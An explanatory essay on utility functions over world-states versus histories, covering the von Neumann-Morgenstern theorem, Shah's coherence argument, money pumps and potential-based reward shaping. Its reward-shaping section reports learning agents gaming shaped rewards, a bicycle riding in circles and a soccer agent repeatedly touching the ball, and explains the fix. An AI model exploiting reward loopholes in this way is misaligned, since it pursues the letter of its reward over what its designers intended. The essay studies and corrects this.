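# Utility over world-states versus utility over trajectories: what each rules out

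## What is the difference between valuing states and valuing histories?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent, such as a person or a program, as assigning a number, called a utility, to each way things could turn out, weighting each utility by its probability, and choosing the option with the highest sum. A traveller's utility might depend only on where she ends up, or on the whole trip, including her route and what she did along the way. Which behavior counts as inconsistent depends on what the utilities are assigned to. If she cares only about her destination and her money, she has no reason to pay for a loop that brings her back to where she began, but if she cares about the trip, she may have a very good reason.

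### States, actions and policies

A *world-state*, or simply a state, is a description of the world at one moment, at a stated level of detail. For example, "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot is in the kitchen with its battery at 40 percent" are states in two different models of the same robot. An *action* is what the agent does at one step. A *history*, or *trajectory*, is the whole sequence of states (or observations) and actions. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation, and a *memoryless* policy depends only on the current state, regardless of how or when the agent reached it.

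Most of the mathematics uses the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, whatever came before. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, build it from six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The agent collects a reward at each step, and the *return* of a history is the discounted sum

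$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, the usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now, and at 0.99 about 0.90. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a smaller factor makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards meaningful over an endless history, which can otherwise have an infinite return (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

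The reward in this formula is a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the latest step. A reward that depends on earlier events which the current state does not record is *non-Markovian*. Usage varies, so readers can't tell from the word "reward" alone what a writer's reward function takes as input. In the essay *Utility versus Reward function*, for example, a reward function takes in all past actions and observations, while a utility function takes in states of the world.

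### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries a utility function can represent. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, in rising order of preference. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

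Such measurement works only if her preferences meet four conditions, the axioms of the theorem:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if Bangkok lies between the other two cities, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her as Bangkok.
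- Independence: if she likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she also likes a gamble between Bangkok and Cardiff at least as much as the same gamble with Amsterdam in Bangkok's place. The part that the gambles share makes no difference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. Each axiom has its critics. More important for this question, the theorem does not specify what an outcome is. The outcomes can be any finite set, such as a set of cities, bank balances or complete biographies.

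In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) apply the theorem to histories. Transitivity then forbids ranking one history above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, but it has no bearing on a single history in which somebody walks in a circle. The two kinds of circle are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires deciding what counts as an outcome.

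The preferences in the theorem also cover every possible pair of lotteries, most of which nobody will offer the agent. An outside observer can infer only *revealed preferences*, the ones the agent shows through its choices among available options.

### Five domains for a utility function

Suppose an agent is in a building with three rooms, A, B and C, each connected to the other two. It starts in A with 10 coins and acts three times. Each time, it either stays where it is for free or pays one coin to move to another room. A state consists of the agent's room and its number of coins. If the agent stays in A throughout, it finishes at (A, 10). If it goes from A to B to C and back to A, it passes through (B, 9) and (C, 8) and finishes at (A, 7).

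The table takes the possible domains of utility from the narrowest to the widest, with one sample utility function for each and no discounting.

| Utility depends on | Sample utility function | Stay in A | A to B to C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final state | coins left at the end | 10 | 7 |
| a sum of Markov rewards on states | coins held after each step, plus 4 whenever the room is B or C | 30 | 32 |
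| a sum of Markov rewards on transitions | 2 for each move in the direction A-B-C-A, minus the coin spent | 0 | 3 |
| the history of observations | 1 for seeing A, B, C, A in that order, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the history of actions and observations | 1 for staying three times while tapping a foot, otherwise 0 | 1 with tapping, 0 without | 0 |

*Final-state utility* depends only on the last entry of the history. The agent need not like coins, and it could rank (A, 7) above (A, 10). But it must give the tour the same value as the reverse tour from A to C to B to A, because both end in the same state. There are 27 three-step histories in the building, and they end in only 9 different states, so defining a final-state utility requires setting 9 numbers instead of the 27 needed for a utility over histories.

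When rewards depend on states, the time spent in each state along the way counts. In the table's example, the tour beats staying in A because B and C carry a bonus, though moving to B and remaining there would beat both, with 39. Final-state utility is the special case in which every reward before the last is zero, provided the state includes whether this is the last step.

A reward on transitions can favor particular moves as well as the states they lead to. The tour now scores 3 and the reverse tour −3, though both end at (A, 7). The reward still cannot depend on anything before the latest step unless the state records it. If the state listed only the room, the move from C to A would earn the same reward whether or not the agent had been in B.

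A utility function over observation histories doesn't have that limit, because it can assign any number to each complete sequence of observations. But it depends on what the agent observes rather than on what is actually there. Suppose the agent recognizes rooms by the letters on their doors, and somebody swaps the letters on B and C. A walk through the rooms in the wrong order would then earn the full utility of 1.

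The widest domain also includes the agent's actions. In the plain version of the building this makes no difference, because the agent's next observation reveals what it did. If the agent can stay put in two ways, with or without tapping its foot, the letters and coins are the same in both cases, and only a utility that includes actions can rank one above the other. A reward on transitions may also depend on the action, which complicates the ordering of the domains. Such a reward fits inside the domain of observation histories only when the observations reveal both the state and the action.

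The middle domains are narrow because their rewards are Markov, not because the rewards are added up. Bowling and colleagues note that any utility over histories becomes a sum of rewards if the reward for each step is the change in utility that the step brings, $r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the new step. If an agent wants the tour and gives every unfinished walk a utility of 0, the rewards for the tour's three steps are 0, 0 and 1. But the last reward is 1 only if the earlier steps were the right ones, and in general computing such a reward requires a complete memory of the history.

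Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including arbitrary functions of trajectories, and suspect that none of the most expressive ones is tractable to optimize in general. This is one practical reason to use narrower domains. Another reason is that every behavior fits some utility function over histories.

Researchers work with several of these domains. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from comparisons between pairs of outcomes. Some of the earlier researchers they review compare whole histories, while others compare only the states at the final step. The paper's own model compares state-action pairs.

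### Two goals that no single state can certify

Some sensible goals can't be defined over final states alone, however detailed the description of those states. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives two examples. In the first, an author wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't settle whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or falsified. In the second, which Ngo got from AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, a musician wants to play a great song in its entirety, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

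Rewards on states do not obviously capture the author's wish for her book to have a reader every year for a thousand years. Suppose she gets a reward of 1 for each year with a reader, without discounting. One plan guarantees readers for 999 years and none in the last, and another is a coin toss between a full thousand years of readers and none at all. The first plan has the higher expected total, 999 to 500, but it is certain to fail at what she wanted, while the second has an even chance of succeeding. To fix this, the state would have to record whether the book has had a reader every year so far.

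Ngo considers the technical objection that if the laws of physics are reversible, the exact microscopic state of the universe fixes its entire past, so the present state does contain every reader the book ever had. He sets this aside because expectations about advanced AI should not depend on such low-level features of physics. He also points out that the objection has an unwelcome consequence: if each state contains its whole past, preferences over states have every problem that preferences over histories have. His reply seems right, and it shows how much the contrast between valuing states and valuing histories depends on describing states fairly coarsely.

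Ngo thinks that deontologists and virtue ethicists are more accurately described as caring about trajectories than about states, and that almost everyone sometimes reasons as they do. A person who refuses to lie even when lying would change nothing else has a *conduct preference*, a preference about how she acts along the way rather than about the resulting state.

### Memory in the goal and memory in the agent

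Whether an agent values states or histories is a separate question from whether it needs memory to act. An agent whose preferences depend on history can sometimes satisfy them with a policy that ignores it, and an agent that values only states can still need a policy that uses history.

Suppose the agent in the three rooms wants only to finish in the room that holds a prize, which is either B or C. A light in A flashes once to show which room it is, a step before the doors open. The goal concerns only the final state, but the agent still has to remember the flash. This is a *partially observable* MDP. In the textbook account in *9.5 Decision Processes*, the reward in such a problem still depends on the states and the action, but the agent gets only partial or noisy observations of the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separates the state of the world from the agent's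 internal state, which the agent updates with each observation, and treats the ordinary MDP as the simplified case in which the two are the same.

In that simplified case, when a finite MDP runs indefinitely, some memoryless policy does as well as any policy that depends on the past. Under a standard condition on the transitions, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove a similar result for their pairwise comparisons, even when those comparisons are cyclic (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A).

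An agent whose utility is 1 for the tour and 0 for every other history has a preference that depends on the whole walk, but it needs no memory to produce the tour. It can follow the rule "from A go to B, from B go to C, from C go to A."

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, formalizes the distinction. Even when the physical state is Markov, a decision maker's preferences may depend on the entire history. Under certain conditions, Haskell can split what must be remembered into a *belief* part, which bears on prediction and the evaluation of risk, and a *taste* part, which bears on current utility and attitudes to time. For someone with a habit, what she consumed yesterday changes what today's consumption is worth to her, even if she knows everything about her present circumstances. Her memory of yesterday's consumption therefore belongs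 to taste, unlike the memory of the flashing light, which belongs to belief.

Mixing up the two kinds of memory can make sensible behavior look foolish. Ngo mentions an agent that goes from a good state to a bad one and back in order to learn something. In the three rooms, it might pay one coin to look into B and another to return. If the state includes only the room and the coins, the agent has gone from (A, 10) to (A, 8) and gained nothing. But it now knows what is in B, and the state includes that knowledge only if the agent's memory counts as part of it.

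## Does maximizing utility over histories rule out any behavior?

Maximizing utility over histories rules out almost no behavior. For any deterministic policy, some utility function over histories makes that policy optimal, however pointless its behavior looks. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used this fact against a popular argument about advanced AI, and researchers still disagree about how much it weakens that argument.

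The argument relies on *dominated strategies*. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In Arbital's reference article *Coherence theorems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that, broadly speaking, these theorems show that an agent must be following a dominated strategy if its behavior fits no consistent preference ordering. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes how people use such results to predict that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility. Shah accepts that such a system would look like an expected-utility maximizer to us, but objects that everything else does too.

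### A utility function for every policy

A deterministic policy $\pi$ picks one action for each history so far. Call the history up to step $t$ $h_t$ and the action that follows it $a_t$, and give each complete history $h$ the utility

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_t) \text{ at every step } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The expected utility of any policy is then the probability that all its actions match those of $\pi$. For $\pi$ itself that probability is 1, and no history has a utility above 1, so $\pi$ is optimal. The proof also works in a world with chance events, because $U_\pi$ scores only the agent's actions.

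Suppose a robot either twitches or rests in each of ten seconds, and its wiring makes it twitch at seconds 2, 3, 7 and 10. The intervals look random and serve no purpose. There are 1,024 possible sequences of twitches and rests, and $U_\pi$ assigns utility 1 to this one and 0 to the other 1,023. A robot that makes its last twitch a second early gets 0. One that decides by a fair coin toss each second whether to twitch has an expected utility of 1/1,024.

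Shah's own version gives each action a score of 1 if $\pi$ would have taken it after that history and 0 otherwise, then adds up the scores. The robot with the early last twitch would score 8 out of 10, since it departs from $\pi$ at seconds 9 and 10. For histories of fixed length, $\pi$ remains the best policy under this version even after a slip, whereas under the all-or-nothing version every continuation after a slip scores 0. But Shah's version can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the history lasts. If the twitch at second 10 switched the robot off, and resting would let it run for 100 seconds, the robot could give up one point at second 10 and collect 90 more afterwards. The all-or-nothing version avoids this problem.

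Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already used a similar construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They consider the set of all histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends, and reward the system every few steps if and only if its history belongs to that set. They argue that if the set is not empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy stay within it. This also requires that some policy can guarantee a history in the set, which would be impossible if, for example, the set contained only histories in which a coin lands heads. Shah's construction always meets this condition, because an agent can follow its own policy. Leike and colleagues also warn that a reward function can exist in theory but be useless in practice, for example because a learned model cannot represent it or would need too much feedback to learn it.

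The construction requires histories of actions and observations, the widest of the five domains, because the robot's twitches, like the tapping foot, may not change what it observes.

Shah's other two examples are an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A" and one that follows a table listing a randomly generated action for every possible history. He sees no particular way to exploit any of these agents, and finds it hard to say that the twitching robot has preferences at all. A robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, but the twitching robot does nothing to prevent a breakdown. If it breaks down at second 6, an observer can choose a utility function that ranks histories with a breakdown at second 6 above all others.

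### Randomizing

One restriction on policies survives. Suppose an agent follows policy $\sigma$ with probability $p$ and policy $\tau$ otherwise. Its expected utility is

$$p\,EU(\sigma) + (1-p)\,EU(\tau),$$

which is a weighted average and so cannot exceed the larger of the two values. An agent that maximizes utility over histories may be willing to toss a coin between two equally good policies, but it never strictly prefers the toss to both of them.

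Suppose a parent has one concert ticket and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the ticket to either child. No utility function fits this preference if histories record only who gets the ticket. But if they also record the toss, a function that assigns 2 to histories with a fair toss and 1 to all others fits it. So maximizing expected utility over histories rules out a strict preference for randomizing only when the histories don't record the randomizing. This result also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to the policy behind them. For example, a striker would have a good reason to toss a coin if the goalkeeper could read her plans but couldn't predict how the coin would land.

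An observer would struggle to detect a violation of this rule. One run of a robot that twitches at random looks the same as one run of a robot programmed to produce that sequence. The difference shows over many runs, but the random robot is still optimal for a utility function that rates all sequences equally. The theory rules out only a strict preference for randomizing rather than following any fixed sequence.

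### Hypothetical and observed preferences

Because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms also apply to choices that nobody will offer the agent, it can break them by what it says. Suppose an agent in the three-room building says it would rather stay in A than take the tour from A to B to C and back. It also says it would rather have an even chance of the tour and the reverse tour than an even chance of staying and the reverse tour. The first statement requires $U(\text{stay}) > U(\text{tour})$. The second requires

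$$\tfrac12 U(\text{tour}) + \tfrac12 U(\text{reverse}) > \tfrac12 U(\text{stay}) + \tfrac12 U(\text{reverse}),$$

and hence $U(\text{tour}) > U(\text{stay})$. No utility function over histories satisfies both, because the agent has violated independence.

An observer can't detect such a conflict from a single run, because only one history happens. Shah points out that in a deterministic world the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and an observer can always construct one by putting the history that happened at the top.

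Resetting the agent and offering it a different choice doesn't solve the problem, because the offer is part of the history. Staying in A after turning down the tour and staying in A after turning down the reverse tour are different histories. Three trials that appear to show a cycle may therefore involve six different outcomes and no cycle. To establish a contradiction, the experimenter has to ask about choices the agent will never face, or find out whether it cares about the differences between these histories. Shah considers defining preferences by how an agent would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think, but he objects that the same definition could apply to a thermostat or a rock.

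Shah's construction takes the agent's entire policy as given, including its responses to histories that never occur. This defeats one defense of the bare theorem, which is that engineers can often work out what a system would do in many situations, and that this full counterfactual behavior is harder to rationalize than what it did once. The defense does succeed if someone specifies a goal in advance. Suppose an agent walks from A to B, where there is a prize. If the prize moves to C, the agent goes to C, and if the direct door to C is locked, it goes through B. The hypothesis that it wants to finish in the room with the prize predicts all three walks, but it doesn't fit the twitching robot, which would keep to its pattern wherever the prize was.

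Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an expected-utility maximizer. He grants that Shah's construction is sound, but points out that nobody can use it to predict the twitching robot, because writing down the utility function requires already knowing the twitches. A program that prints "twitch" repeatedly would predict the robot just as well as one that models the world and searches for the action with the highest utility, and it would be shorter. A chess program, however, is often much easier to predict by asking which move helps it win than by working through its code by hand.

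Shah replied that a related test, on which a system seems goal-directed if an observer can best predict it by assuming it has goals, proves too much as an argument about AI risk. Many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by imagining that it has goals, but they need not worry that it will take over the world. This objection weakens the version of the test that depends on the observer's abilities much more than the version about the shortest program. But a commenter on Fernandez's essay pointed out a practical drawback of the shortest-program version, which is that anyone who has worked out a system's behavior well enough to apply it could probably check directly whether the system would deceive people.

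### Indifference

Defining utility over states instead of histories also rules out very little behavior on its own. An agent that is indifferent between all states maximizes its utility whatever it does, so every policy is optimal for some utility function over states. To say that the agent in the three-room building wasted three coins on the tour, we have to assume that it strictly prefers having more coins.

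One could exclude agents that are indifferent too often. If somebody drew utilities for the nine possible final states at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie between any two would be zero. But the cutoff for too much indifference is a matter of judgment, and an observer could still choose utilities that fit what happened. A utility function that puts (A, 7) above every other final state makes the tour optimal even if no two final states tie. Final-state utility can rule out behavior when we compare several choices or know independently what the agent values. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes the related point that an observer's ability to rationalize behavior does not make it coherent according to the agent's actual preferences.

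### Outcomes that somebody cares about

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, proposed defining utility over groups of histories, as a middle way between states and complete histories. Histories belong to the same group, and count as one outcome, if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. An optimization process is anything that selects for results, such as a company or natural selection. No such process is likely to distinguish a robot twitching at second 9 from one twitching at second 10, so both histories belong to the same group and no utility function over groups can rank one above the other. This rules out the tailor-made utility function that Shah's construction requires.

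The proposal has good precedent, because decision theorists normally describe outcomes at the level of detail that people care about. But it doesn't rule out the twitching itself. If all 1,024 sequences fall into one group, they have the same utility, so the robot's pattern is optimal. Twitching is a mistake only if the robot could have done something that led to a better group, such as charging a battery it needed later. The choice of groups also depends on facts about which processes exist and what they select for, which can't be derived from mathematics. A critic of the proposal said that if the argument depends on such facts, the coherence theorems add little to it.

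### What Shah was arguing against

Shah's essay separates two claims: that an agent's intelligence alone shows that it has goals, and that humans are particularly likely to build agents with goals. He argues only against the first. He accepts that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but notes that this is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the theorem. He also expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

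In later discussion he said that his essay did not show that arguments for AI risk are wrong, only that they rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems. He also accepted that expected utility theory can make substantive predictions about a particular system once we know which resources are scarce, as with a bacterium swimming in search of food. These concessions resolve much of the disagreement. Many of his critics were defending conclusions about agents that care about outcomes, while he was asking why an agent must care about outcomes at all.

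### Are agents that don't maximize utility dominated?

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged a different step. He argued that there are no coherence theorems in the relevant sense, because none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Theorems about "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Some critics replied that these are real theorems about a kind of coherence and that Thornley was only disputing what to call them, but that reply doesn't identify a theorem of the kind he said was missing.

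Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this, though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. She starts with the egg and the dollar. Somebody offers her the album for both, then the egg alone for the album. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has lost a dollar for nothing.

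She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses to take the egg alone. Thornley shows that this rule protects her from every such series of trades without making her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them.

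Whether she trades the album for the egg now depends on what she turned down before, so her policy depends on history even though her preferences concern only what she ends up owning. No utility function over her possessions represents those preferences. She has no strict preference between the album and the egg alone, or between the album and the egg with the dollar, so all three would need the same utility. But she strictly prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. Shah's construction still provides a utility function over histories for which her policy is optimal. Thornley and Shah can both be right about her, because Thornley is asking what represents her preferences between possessions, while Shah is asking what fits her behavior.

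## When is going round in a circle a mistake?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a customer who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers her a free switch to onion, followed by a free switch to mushroom, and she accepts both. She is back to mushroom and has a penny less. Philosophers call someone a *money pump* if a trader can take their money in this way.

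Yudkowsky credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with a version that uses cities. A traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. If she starts in San Francisco and pays $50 for each trip to a city she prefers, after three trips she is back in San Francisco with $150 less.

These two lose only because they pay for the swaps. Going round the circle for free would just take time. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that they can't escape by refusing on principle to pay for any swap. A strict preference has some margin, so there should be some amount, however small, that the customer would pay to get the slice she prefers.

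The trades don't have to involve money either. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than what she started with if she values apples at all.

### Paying to end up where you started

Suppose the agent in the three-room building walks from A to B to C and back to A, paying a coin for each move, and that it makes each move because it strictly prefers the next state to the one it is in. Then

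$$u(B,9) > u(A,10), \qquad u(C,8) > u(B,9), \qquad u(A,7) > u(C,8),$$

and therefore $u(A,7) > u(A,10)$. But if the agent likes having more coins, $u(A,10) > u(A,7)$. No utility function over final states satisfies both.

This derivation treats each move as if it were the last. An agent that considers all three moves together might enter a room it dislikes to reach a better one, so we can't infer its preferences from individual moves. The tour is still a mistake for such an agent, and the proof is shorter. The tour ends at (A, 7), staying put ends at (A, 10), and only the final state affects the agent's utility.

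The same is true of any longer walk that includes a paid circle. The agent can wait instead of circling, then carry on exactly as before and finish in the same room with more coins. So under final-state utility, a paid circle is a loss whenever the agent values coins, can wait for free, and brings nothing back from the trip, such as knowledge of what is in B.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, points out that the argument depends heavily on assuming the customer cares which pizza she ends up eating. In his retelling, she pays a penny for every swap. If she has no interest in pizza and simply enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, she is buying cheap entertainment and gets what she pays for each time. Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, ideally long after, from preferences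 that can also depend on what happens along the way.

Somebody watching only the swaps couldn't tell Byrnes's customer from Yudkowsky's. But if the waiter put all three slices on the customer's table and charged a penny for each swap, Yudkowsky's customer would keep paying and Byrnes's would stop.

Gustafsson's theory need not imply that she is making a mistake either. He defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so her final outcomes include the waiter's errands. How freely one may redescribe outcomes in this way is a further problem.

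### Rewards for being somewhere

If an agent gets its rewards from the states it is in and can stay where it is, going round a circle is never strictly better than staying in the best state on that circle.

To prove this, call the state with the highest reward on the circle $s^*$. Compare an agent that keeps circling with one that follows the same path until it first reaches $s^*$ and then stays there. The two collect the same rewards up to that point. Afterwards the circling agent gets at most $r(s^*)$ at each step, so, counting from the arrival at $s^*$,

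$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s^*) = \frac{r(s^*)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The circle can tie with staying if all its states are equally good, but it can't win.

For example, suppose moving is free and each step gives a reward of 1, 5 or 3 for ending in A, B or C. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that is in B and stays there collects a total discounted reward of 50. If it keeps going round through C and A instead, it collects about 29. The argument also works for walks that aren't circles.

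The proof fails if the agent can't stay in one state. A pilot waiting to land wants to be near the airport, which is a preference about the aircraft's state, but the aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the pilot flies in circles. The proof also fails if staying in one place changes the state. An animal that stays in one berry patch soon empties it, so it may do best to go round several patches while the berries grow back.

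### Rewards for moving

When rewards depend on transitions, going round in a circle can be the best choice even if the agent is free to stay put. Under the sample reward from the three-room example, each move in the direction A-B-C-A earns the agent 1 after it pays the coin, staying earns 0, and a move the other way earns −1. Going round the circle once therefore earns 3, more than any of the other 26 three-step histories.

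A night watchman is in a similar position if his employer pays him for each checkpoint he passes in the right order. He earns nothing by staying in any one room. By the proof above, if he can stop wherever he likes, no reward for being in particular rooms could make him strictly prefer the round to every alternative.

If staying in place brings no reward and there is no discounting, an agent gains by repeating a circle whenever the rewards around it add up to more than zero. This is intended for a patrol, but it can also happen by accident when engineers add rewards to help an agent learn.

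### The bicycle that rode in circles

An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards for apparent progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent on two tasks at once, balancing on a bicycle and riding it to a goal.

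In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap counted as roughly 40 to 100 metres of progress.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account and gives a small model of the fault. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions raises the reward for that move to 2, while a backward move still gets −1. Going forward and back again then earns a total of 1,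 instead of −2. Riding straight to the goal earns 106, but without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth for long enough.

Discounting can hide the fault. At a discount factor of 0.9, riding straight to the goal is worth about 78 and going back and forth forever is worth about 6. At 0.999, riding straight is worth about 106 and going back and forth about 501, so the bicycle never arrives. In a similar example from Murphy, a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win.

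### Rewards that can't pay for circles

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting, this is just the change in potential, so an agent that returns to where it started loses any bonus it gained along the way. If the four positions in Klassen's row have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still gets a bonus of 3, but a move back now gets a penalty of 3. Going forward and back therefore lowers the total reward by 2, as it did without the bonus.

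With discounting, add up the shaping rewards along a history of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum *telescopes*. If the history never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy gets this total from a given starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same.

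Without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. They are then a final-state utility spread over the steps, and they can't make a circle worthwhile for the same reason that final-state utility can't. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that potential-based shaping was originally motivated by the fact that it leaves the total reward around a loop unchanged.

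With discounting, a circle of $L$ steps that returns to $s$ earns a shaping reward of $(\gamma^L-1)\Phi(s)$, which is generally not zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore corrects the claim that a circle earns no shaping reward to the weaker claim that no policy can raise its total by looping, although single steps around the circle may earn something. Suppose every room has a potential of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Three steps round the building earn 2.71, but so do three steps of standing still, and the total over an endless history is 10 whatever the agent does.

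This matters in practice because the theorem is about optimal policies, and an agent in training doesn't have one yet. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines a navigation task in which the potential is minus the scaled distance to the goal. An agent that turns on the spot or bumps into a wall still gets a small bonus at every step, and the bonus increases with its distance from the goal. Adding a constant to make all the potentials positive turns the bonus for standing still into a small penalty.

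If a history stops after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, so an agent might prefer to stop in a state with a high potential. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. A time limit can still stop the agent in a non-terminal state, but in the navigation task, with a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the remaining term is less than 4 percent of that state's potential.

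Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the original rewards or how actions change the state, potential-based bonuses are the only bonuses on transitions guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it. Any other bonus will lead the agent to a suboptimal policy in some environment, though not necessarily in the designer's.

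### Looking ahead

Yudkowsky's customer loses her penny partly because she doesn't think about the next offer. Gustafsson considers a coffee drinker whose cyclic preferences are easier to understand. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

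Suppose she has a cup with one lump, and a trader tells her he will make three offers: three lumps for her one, then two for three, then one for two at a price of one cent. She can reason backwards that she would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and a cent less. She prefers three lumps to that, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and loses nothing.

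Gustafsson's reply is to change the order of the offers. In his *Upfront Money Pump*, the trader first asks for a cent to go away and leave her with her one lump. If she refuses, he will offer her two lumps in exchange for it, and if she refuses that too, he will offer three. She reasons backwards again:

- At the last offer, she would swap one lump for three.
- Refusing two lumps therefore means ending up with three, and she prefers two, so she would accept two.
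- Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with two lumps, and she prefers one lump minus a cent.

So she pays a cent for a cup she already had. If her preferences don't change when she has slightly more or less money, she can lose more than a million dollars over a longer series of offers. Foresight makes her easier to exploit, because she correctly predicts that she will act on her cyclic preferences later.

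### Remembering offers and keeping to plans

She would be safe if she could count on herself to refuse. One way is to remember past offers and follow the rule that protected the owner of the Fabergé egg, which is never to take anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She first refuses to pay the cent, which means turning down one lump minus a cent. She then refuses two lumps, because she likes them less than that, and three lumps, because she likes them less than two, so she keeps her cup and her cent.

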